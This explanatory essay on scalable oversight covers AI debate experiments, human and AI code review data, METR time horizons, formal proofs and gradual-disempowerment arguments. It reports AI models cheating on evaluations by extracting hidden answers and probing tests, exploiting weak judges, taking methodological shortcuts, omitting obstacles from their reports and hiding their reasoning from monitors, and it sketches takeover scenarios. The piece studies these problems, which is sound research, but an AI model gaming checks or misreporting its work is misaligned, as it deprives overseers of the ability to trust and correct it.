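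Real debaters may be unable to find the flaw in an opponent's argument. A dishonest debater could argue that an additive is safe using a thousand steps of biochemistry, one of which is wrong. Its opponent might be sure that the conclusion is false but not know which step to challenge. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments.

Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to stop a debater from winning by hiding a mistake where nobody can find it. A prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each of them a probability. The prover then has to choose a smaller claim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither debater can find a flaw in the probabilities, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding its mistake.

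The 2025 paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computing power. An honest prover can win if it has a stable argument, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not have a large effect on the conclusion. (An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a revision from July 2026 corrects this.)

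Suppose an additive is safe only if none of a hundred independent reactions occurs. If each has a 99.9% chance of not occurring, the additive has about a 90% chance of being safe. If the estimator says 99% instead, that chance falls to about 37%. Hardly anybody could tell 99.9% from 99%, so this argument is unstable, and the prover would lose even if the additive were safe. Rejecting the additive is cautious, but if it is useful, people may be left ill.

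The person judging can also make mistakes. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 10% and 5%, a false claim survives one round at most 15% of the time and three independent rounds at most 0.34% of the time. But the rounds are unlikely to be independent if the AI has learned which mistakes the person tends to make.

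Even a correct verdict can leave the judge with a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can choose and frame true evidence to influence how judges interpret it and what they decide later. For example, debaters might correctly establish that an additive doesn't damage the kidneys, but dwell on this so long that the toxicologist forgets to ask about the liver.

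### What happens when people judge with help?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from people who weren't experts in the subjects debated. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or concentrated on exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one answer, in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general subject.

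Another group of judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the two answers whether or not that answer was right. The table shows how often people chose the correct answer before and after the AI arguments. In the last two rows, small groups of people read a debate and then voted.

| Type of help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
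| Debate, then a vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser made judges more confident but not more accurate. Debate clearly did better, but the table may overstate its benefit. Judges in the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and people who start unusually low often improve a little when they answer again, whatever they read before doing so. They finished only about 9 points above the judges who had a single adviser. The questions were also about facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and no outside expert had checked the answers.

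More confident judges were still more accurate after a debate. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Developers could perhaps train reward models only on the more confident judgements. Discussing the debate with other people did not make judges more accurate, so the benefit of groups came from combining separate votes.

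In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 without seeing the scientific articles that the AI debaters could cite. Carro and colleagues report that their own study found larger gains in accuracy, although their judges started from a lower level.

People may do better when they can look at the evidence themselves. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, using online research. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Using people's votes for these sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%,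 or 91.3% when people also saw the evidence the AI had found.

Raters' accuracy depended heavily on what the assistant showed them. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on the 280 difficult sentences. Only one, search results together with quotations from the sources, significantly improved individual raters' accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped a great deal when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. A short debate seemed to have no effect, possibly because raters ignored it.

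Once raters had more practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than raters without help. A toxicologist should therefore probably see the studies an assistant finds before its conclusion, if she sees the conclusion at all. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that it is hard to meaningfully help people who have seen an answer from an AI they know is usually right.

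Similar problems arise when people check the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found errors faster when a new display showed them the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also became more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A reward model trained on their judgements would learn the same errors, although the judgements would take less time to collect.

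*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found better results in court cases where the defendant never responds. Reviewers checked whether each claim met a set of legal requirements, and AI help made them faster and more accurate. They sometimes relied on the AI too much but still caught most of its mistakes. The researchers recommend AI help for tasks where people can check an answer faster than they can find one. Recursive reward modelling is also based on the assumption that checking is faster.

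### Can AI models judge instead?

Debate helps some AI judges but not others. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Using several copies of one model didn't solve the problem. The researchers gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true beliefs about a subject and others false ones, then had them discuss a debate in groups of three. Outnumbered judges with a true belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with a false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. In groups that mixed different models and personas, these numbers were reversed.

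Debate can still be useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy fell even as its reward rose. The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it in that role for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong.

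Solution accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training that rewarded correct final answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued, which may be the more useful result because developers can't tell when to stop training if nobody has the right answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's tendency to favour longer criticisms. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate. The researchers solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but they acknowledge that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a difficult point. They expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

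AI debaters may help judges more if they aren't rewarded for winning. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI models work together to find exactly where they disagreed and examine the evidence. Other models without expertise in the subject then judged the answers with 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate.

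A critic is also of limited use if it knows no more than the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate helped in the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a large gap in ability is dangerous too. The paper cites earlier work on four games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the system being overseen became stronger.

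### Questions that do not split into checkable parts

These methods suit the case of the kidney-damaging compound. Assistants can ask whether the compound builds up in the body, whether it reaches the kidneys and whether people who drank it had more kidney disease. A toxicologist can check the evidence for each answer.

Leike and colleagues think most questions can be broken down in a similar way. They compare each extra assistant to another layer in a logical statement, such as "There is an additive for which, whatever objection an assistant raises, the toxicologist finds a good answer." Mathematicians can write almost any statement they care about with enough of these layers, so Leike and colleagues suggest that recursive reward modelling could cover a very wide range of tasks. But somebody still has to judge correctly whether each final objection has a good answer.

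The memory additive causes trouble at that point. Assistants could find out which memories the residents share and how they feel about it, and debaters could give the best reasons for and against calling the sharing an injury. Those reasons might help people decide what they value. But if reflection leaves the question open, no fact would show which debater deserved to win, and training would reward whichever one was more persuasive.

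People can also struggle to break a judgement into smaller steps, even when they make it well. A strong chess player may see that a position is good without being able to list the reasons. An AI may also have concepts that people lack, and people would have to learn those concepts before they could judge an argument that uses them.

### Teaching people what machines know

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher, thinks AI assistance can sometimes widen the range of situations people can judge. In her 2023 talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, she compared the problem to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, a kind of affection that grows slowly and is never romantic. Someone from another culture has to learn a lot about Korean life to understand it properly. She argues that people will likewise have to learn new concepts to communicate with AI systems whose concepts differ from theirs.

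Kim and her colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in the program's internal representations that were stronger in the lines of play it chose than in those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another AI could learn it from examples and use it in new positions. This test ruled out 96% of the candidates. They also selected for patterns that were hard to describe using patterns from human games.

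The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions. They then saw what AlphaZero would have played, without any explanation, and finally chose moves in new positions that used the same concepts. Their choices improved, some of them significantly. In one example, AlphaZero gives up its queen for less valuable pieces to gain a long-term advantage. People rarely do this unless they get something immediate in return, such as checkmate, but the grandmasters could understand the idea afterwards. There were other concepts that none of them learned.

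The water company could try something similar. If an AI had a concept of some unknown biological process, it might teach the toxicologist to recognise compounds that disrupt that process. She could then label new compounds for the reward model. But AlphaZero's wins had shown that its ideas worked. An AI's concept of harm would have no such record in cases where nobody knows the right answer, so the toxicologist might learn to share the AI's mistakes.

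### Checking results without understanding them

People can sometimes reward a good result without understanding how an AI achieved it, for example by using a program to check code or mathematical answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards can also come from observable changes in a system's environment, such as the outcome of a game.

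By measuring outcomes, researchers might even detect a poison that acts through undiscovered biology. If volunteers who drank it died earlier than similar volunteers who didn't, researchers would have strong evidence of harm without knowing how it worked. But if the poison raised the chance of dying in a given year from 1.0% to 1.1%, they would need to follow about 163,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. They would have to wait longer if the deaths began only after fifteen years, and they might miss harms they had not thought to record.

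A good result also doesn't show that the method behind it will keep working. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes AI models that solve difficult science problems by shortcuts such as bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the range it could be in. Every step can be correct even though the model has done none of the analysis the problem was meant to test. AI judges tend to miss such shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves. A missed shortcut may not matter if people need only the number, but it does if they take the answer as evidence that the model can handle new problems.

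Formal proof avoids many of these difficulties because every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. A program such as Lean checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. A proof with a million steps can therefore be about as trustworthy as one with ten, even if an AI wrote it and nobody understands it. People only have to trust the checking program and check that the theorem states what they wanted to know.

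That last condition is usually manageable in mathematics because mathematicians define exactly what they study. The water company could also use proofs for parts of its problem. With a mathematical model of its pumps and pipes, it might prove that the concentration of an additive never exceeds two milligrams per litre. The proof would be only as reliable as the model, but engineers can test the model against measurements.

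Proving that two milligrams per litre is harmless would be much harder. The company would need a mathematical model of the human body and a formal definition of harm. If it defined harmless as "no damage to any of these organs, according to this model", a valid proof could show that the hidden poison meets the definition, because the model would leave out the biology that the poison disrupts. The memory additive could meet it too, since no organ fails. To write a better definition, someone would have to decide whether sharing memories is an injury, and a proof checker can't make that decision.

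## How much work that people cannot assess already goes to opaque systems?

Debates, assistants and proof checkers help only if somebody uses them before acting on an AI system's output. Most published figures about deployment don't show whether anybody does, because they measure either capability, such as the length of task a model can complete, or use, such as the share of a company's code that AI writes. A company could let AI write all its code and still have an engineer read every line. Finding out whether people still assess the work requires records of who checks what, and software companies keep unusually good ones.

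### How long a task can a model complete?

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures, which has roughly this form:

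P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × log₂(H / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's horizon, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and k is 0.7, the model completes about 80% of one-hour tasks but only about 20% of sixteen-hour ones. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean people can rely on the model for four hours' work.

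The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reproduces METR's chart of time horizons at 80% success, which rise from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. However, METR has had growing trouble measuring the newest models.

One difficulty is cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it submitted programs designed to reveal the tests it would have to pass. The horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and treats such attempts, so a single number for this model would mean little. (OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's summary.)

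The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded at a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including those who failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any particular horizon.

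Even the trend needs some care in interpretation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

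METR updated its measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

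Results on real work are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

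Naam calculates that, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, the horizon at 80% success on real internal tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Much of the rest is probably because real work is messier than tasks that a program can score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

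All of this is evidence about capability. Even a horizon of several weeks would show that a model can produce, in a single run, something that takes a person a long time to read. It wouldn't show that models were doing work that people can't assess, because METR mostly chooses tasks that people have completed themselves.

### How much work do people hand over?

Companies use AI for much of their programming. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its software in May. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much of that code a person or another model checked first.

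OpenAI's researchers have also rapidly increased their use of agents. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the work agents did each day per researcher grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16.

At that rate, agents do almost 46 hours of work a day for each researcher. If she spent an entire eight-hour day checking it, she would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. That may be enough, because an agent can spend all night on failed attempts and produce a result that takes a minute to check. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial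 human effort to correct, so a quick look will not always be enough.

People can also use AI more while staying closely involved in the work. METR spent eleven weeks examining AI research at Anthropic, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff there mainly used models as assistants rather than replacements. An engineer who asks a model for a function, reads it and asks for a correction adds as much to the share of AI-written code as one who accepts the function without checking it.

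### What happens to review when AI writes the code?

The best direct evidence on assessment comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

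The company roughly met the target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%.

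Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

| Human review | Before, per 100 changes | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were therefore commenting on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Human assessment declined, at least as a share of the work, within about a year.

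It is much less clear whether the software got worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

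Such measures could easily miss a modest decline. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious defect, and that reviewers who comment catch 60% of these defects, reviewers who approve silently catch 10%, and AI review catches none. With the numbers in the table, the share of changes accepted with an undetected defect would rise from 3.6% to 4.1%. The increase is small because half of the changes were already being approved silently. If AI review caught even a fifth of the defects people missed, the company might ship fewer defects per change than before, though it would still be making three times as many changes.

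The catch rates in that example are invented. The real rates would be the most useful thing to know, but He and colleagues did not measure how many errors the human or AI reviewers missed. The earlier experiments on students who judged programs in a hurry suggest that human reviewers could miss many. But professional reviewers know their own code far better than those students knew the programs they judged, so we can't assume they miss errors at the same rate.

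People are also reviewing open-source software less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in public AI research projects. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. By the end of the period, this was true even of code with no trace of AI.

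Fewer comments could mean that reviewers paid less attention, that the code was cleaner, or that an AI tool had already pointed out the trivial problems. The gap in review rates is somewhat harder to explain away, but it did not appear at the company with the mandate. There, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. Human review at that company seems to have fallen because of the volume of changes, not because reviewers singled out AI's work for less scrutiny.

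Interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code at a multinational company fit that explanation. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which reports the interviews, warns that the load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. Some organisations have deliberately given up human review. The software company StrongDM, for example, tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

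### 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. The same opaque system wrote all the manuscripts, but people can assess the ones with Lean proofs much more easily than the rest.

If there is a formal proof, a mathematician only has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims, though this can take some care.

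The other manuscripts need to be checked by an expert in the right specialism. If 300 manuscripts had no formal proof and each took two weeks to check properly, they would need 600 weeks of expert time, spread over fields in which perhaps a few dozen people are qualified. Experts could probably judge most of these results, but other people or AI systems may build on them before they are checked.

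### What can people see of how the systems work?

A person who reads and understands a change to a program doesn't need to know how the model wrote it. If she approves the change without reading it, she relies much more on other evidence, such as an understanding of the model's internal workings, the reasoning it writes out while working, or its final account of what it did.

Interpretability researchers can find representations of particular concepts inside a network and test whether altering them changes its behaviour. The experiments that taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's ideas show how useful this can be, but the researchers were not trying to explain the whole program. Finding a concept of "security flaw" inside a coding model would be valuable, but it would not be enough to explain why the model made a particular change or to show that the change was safe.

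Written reasoning is easier to read, but it seems to be getting less useful as a check. In its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor in some tests than that of the previous version, GPT-6 Astra.

The same assessment found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This may matter more in everyday use, because a researcher with a dozen agents will often read only their reports, and an omission gives her no reason to look further. She could easily have judged the problem if the report had mentioned it.

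### Which of this work can people still assess?

People could have assessed most of the unreviewed code. Engineers still know how to read a 61-line change, and a company could hire more reviewers or merge less. People can judge some long changes only with help, such as an AI reviewer that points to the part that matters. None of the review studies separates these changes from the ones people could judge alone, so we can't tell how much unreviewed code a person would have understood in a few minutes.

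Outsiders are in a worse position than staff. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its researchers had seen internal data and interviewed employees, but still had doubts about how to interpret the evidence. Readers of the report can check much less, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that access for groups like METR is still up to the companies. People with the right documents could assess these claims, so the obstacle here is secrecy rather than human ability.

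Examples of people handing over work that nobody can judge are harder to find. In AI research, the obvious candidates are decisions about which ideas to pursue, since success may take months to confirm, but people seem to have kept most of these decisions so far. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one researcher doubted that the human advantage in choosing ideas would last long. Models are also still weakest in some areas where their work would be very hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

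This is only mildly reassuring, because the available measurements tend to miss work that people cannot judge. OpenAI can estimate a success rate only for tasks where it can tell success from failure. He and colleagues could count reversals only where somebody noticed a problem. If an agent made a mistake that nobody could detect, it would probably be recorded as a success.

These figures also come almost entirely from software and AI research. They don't measure how often doctors, engineers or water companies accept AI proposals they can't evaluate, and a high share of AI-written code is poor evidence about that. If a water company adopted the hidden poison after its toxicologists had run every test and found nothing, its records would show a full human review even though the reviewers couldn't evaluate the proposal.

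## Would reliance on opaque systems outgrow people's ability to judge them?

So far, the work that companies are known to have handed to AI is mostly work that somebody could still assess. The worry about timing is that people will go further before learned concepts such as harm are dependable enough to help. The argument has four premises:

1. People adopt opaque systems in small steps, because the results they can see are good.
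2. Refusing plans that nobody understands is costly, so people who refuse fall behind.
3. Reliance becomes hard to reverse.
4. Learned concepts become dependable over a wide range of situations only later.

If all four premises are true, people will at some point depend on decisions that neither they nor a learned function can judge well. The premise about reversal is more important than it may seem, because if people could easily take the work back, they could do so until a dependable method was available, and the delay would do much less harm.

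### The particle accelerator

In 2018, Christiano described a choice people would face if an AI system proposed a design for a particle accelerator and defended it with a physics argument that nobody could follow. The people in charge could approve the design and see whether it had good consequences, or they could refuse because they didn't understand it. If they always refused, they would permanently give up a large range of things the system could do for them.

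Approving an accelerator's design and watching what happens may be sensible, since physicists can measure whether the beam reaches the planned energy. The same policy would fail with the hidden poison. The water company would see fewer infections, no complaints and normal test results, so it would reasonably trust the system's next proposal a little more.

Refusing opaque plans also becomes a greater disadvantage over time if competitors accept them. Suppose a manufacturer that accepts such plans cuts its costs by 5% a year, while a cautious rival's costs stay the same. After ten years, the first company's costs are about 40% lower. Christiano thinks AI safety is a problem almost entirely because of competitive pressure, since nobody can go slowly while others hurry. He thinks perhaps a third of the problem would remain without that pressure, because most people want to be richer sooner.

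Competition puts more pressure on people to rely on opaque systems in some fields than in others. Water companies rarely have local competitors. Drug makers wait years for trial results, but regulators make their competitors wait too, so no company loses its market by being careful, though the delay still harms patients. The pressure is probably greatest in software and AI research, where competition is intense and few common rules require anyone to understand a plan before using it.

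Instead of approving or refusing the design outright, the people in charge could run a small trial or have a second AI system criticise it. But debate between AI systems has so far improved people's judgements only modestly, and a trial has to last long enough for the harm to appear.

### Why reliance might be hard to reverse

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes how people could lose control without an obvious crisis. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. It can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help him work out whether her election would lead to the kind of society he wants. Success on a measure can also be misleading. Police, for example, can reduce the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints instead of preventing crime. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and Christiano expects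 machine learning to increase that advantage.

For a while, people notice when a measure goes wrong and repair it. As the world becomes more complicated, the repairs become too difficult for human reasoning, so people hand them over to systems that also pursue something measurable. Meanwhile, many people really are getting richer. Christiano thinks that most people may never agree that things have gone wrong, and that countries that slow down will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

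In a 2021 interview with Filan, he gave two reasons why people would struggle to take work back from AI systems. They may have no other way to do it nearly as efficiently. They may also be unsure whether things are going well, and by the time they find out, the AI systems may control whatever people would have used to replace them. He compares humanity to a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens and can't work out whom to hold accountable. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says the most likely dangers would arise in a world where very few people understand the most important domains.

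Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if no AI system schemes against people. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and audiences. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. People who lose influence over the economy will also find it harder to defend their influence over the state.

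Something similar could happen inside the water company. Suppose it lets an AI system run its treatment plant, and each year a tenth of its remaining experienced chemists leave and are not replaced. After ten years, only about 35% of the original group would be left. The company could still switch the system off, but it might not have enough people who know how to run the plant without it. It could prevent this fairly cheaply by keeping some chemists in practice, provided someone plans for it and managers don't cut the funding after several good years.

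Reversal can be slow even when everybody agrees it is necessary. Many cities are still replacing lead water pipes, decades after doctors established that lead is poisonous. But they are replacing them, so "hard to reverse" needn't mean permanent. The comparison doesn't extend to Christiano's more extreme conclusion, which requires AI systems that can stop people from reversing course.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that the slow version of the story is likely enough to be worth worrying about, though it does not claim that any of its objections is decisive. It argues that the story assumes machine learning favours easily measured goals much more strongly than people and their institutions do. Companies already chase profits and police forces chase crime statistics, and societies have coped, if imperfectly. Reward learning also makes the assumption less obvious, because developers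 can now train systems on human judgements of qualities that no simple program can measure. However, approval is easy to measure, and a policy can learn to win more of it without doing better work.

### A simple model

How soon any of this matters depends on how fast two things grow. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the difficulty of the work people delegate doubles every *a* months. The greatest difficulty they can judge, with whatever help they have, doubles every *b* months and starts *L* times ahead. After *t* months, their lead is

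lead = L × 2^(t/b − t/a)

The lead is gone when it falls to 1. If *b* is greater than *a*, this happens after

t = log₂(L) / (1/a − 1/b)

With a starting lead of 8, delegated difficulty doubling every 4 months and judgeable difficulty doubling every 12, the lead is gone in 3 ÷ (1/4 − 1/12) = 18 months. Other numbers give very different results:

| Delegated difficulty doubles every | Judgeable difficulty doubles every | Starting lead | Lead gone after |
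|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 8 times | 18 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 64 times | 36 months |
| 7 months | 12 months | 8 times | 50 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 8 times | 36 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 times | never |

If people's ability to judge opaque systems starts 64 times ahead of the work delegated to those systems, instead of 8 times, the work takes only twice as long to overtake it. That ability stays ahead indefinitely if it grows as fast as the delegated work.

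Nobody has directly measured any of the quantities in the table. The closest available measure is METR's time horizon, which tracks what models can do, not what people delegate to them. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* puts its long-run trend at one doubling every six or seven months. If that trend continued, AI systems would reach tasks that take people a month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Steady doubling is uncertain, though. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually speed up. He also notes that in one forecasting model, changing a single parameter, for which there is little data, moves the arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

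Much less is known about how quickly the range of work people can judge is growing. The debate experiments measured how much help people got from particular systems but didn't track improvement over time. The fall in human code review shows that people are checking a smaller share of the work, but they may still be able to judge as much of it as before.

The model also represents difficulty as a single number, which is too simple. A toxicologist could become twice as good at judging complicated studies every year and still never detect an effect that no study records. Nor would any growth in the range settle the verdict on the memory additive.

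### Does gradual change give people time to correct mistakes?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful in 2019. He expected people to see problems in advance and fix them, because nobody wants to build an AI system that works against its users. He estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people who focus on the long-term future. This estimate depended on his view that progress would probably be gradual. If progress came in a sudden jump, he thought the chance of catastrophe was about 70%, though he was much less sure of that number.

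Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student in AI safety, made a similar argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019). He expected many failures of advanced systems to show early signs, especially if people looked for them. He also expected later researchers to have better tools. For example, he suggested that very strong learning from unlabelled data might supply human concepts and a good starting point for learning values. Large language models have since made that look like a good guess. But he thought some technical problems might arrive with little warning, and he gave about a 10% chance that AI safety is as hard as the most pessimistic researchers believe.

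Gleave pointed out that self-driving cars have a fairly good safety record in a field where the risks are very obvious. When a car crashes, people know within seconds, and engineers can investigate before the next model goes on sale. Gradual progress helps here because people can see each mistake before they go much further.

Harm from the kidney-damaging compound appears only after fifteen years. If the company adopts one new additive a year, it will have added about fifteen more by the time epidemiologists can judge the first. Each step is small, but the company takes all fifteen without the feedback that was supposed to make small steps safe. It could restore the feedback by introducing new additives much more slowly. Even that wouldn't help with the hidden poison if nobody ever connected the deaths with the water.

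AI might also change too fast for such studies. In the 2021 interview, Christiano guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. A fifteen-year study could begin well before the first milestone and finish after the second.

Correcting small failures could hide a larger problem. *What failure looks like* warns that if people deal successfully with small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning that persuades them to take more drastic action. Something similar but milder happened in the experiments on safety judges, where the models became safer overall but the judge missed a growing share of the remaining harm.

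Readers of Shah's argument also questioned whether researchers would respond well to the warnings they did get. One said that machine-learning researchers often apply random fixes until something seems to work. Shah agreed that this happens, but only where the results don't immediately matter. Another pointed to the energy industry, where many people have played down warnings about future risks while the business was profitable. That comparison is worrying because it suggests people could see the warnings about AI and still play them down. But AI companies have a selfish reason to act that energy companies lack, because an AI system that disobeys its developer can also harm the developer directly.

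### Has reward learning already arrived in time?

The timing argument assumes that reward learning will not be useful until after people rely on opaque systems. This can be true only if "useful" means useful in cases people cannot judge directly, such as the kidney-damaging compound or the hidden poison. Developers have used reward learning in commercial chatbots for years, and reward models recognise most harmful replies that people would recognise.

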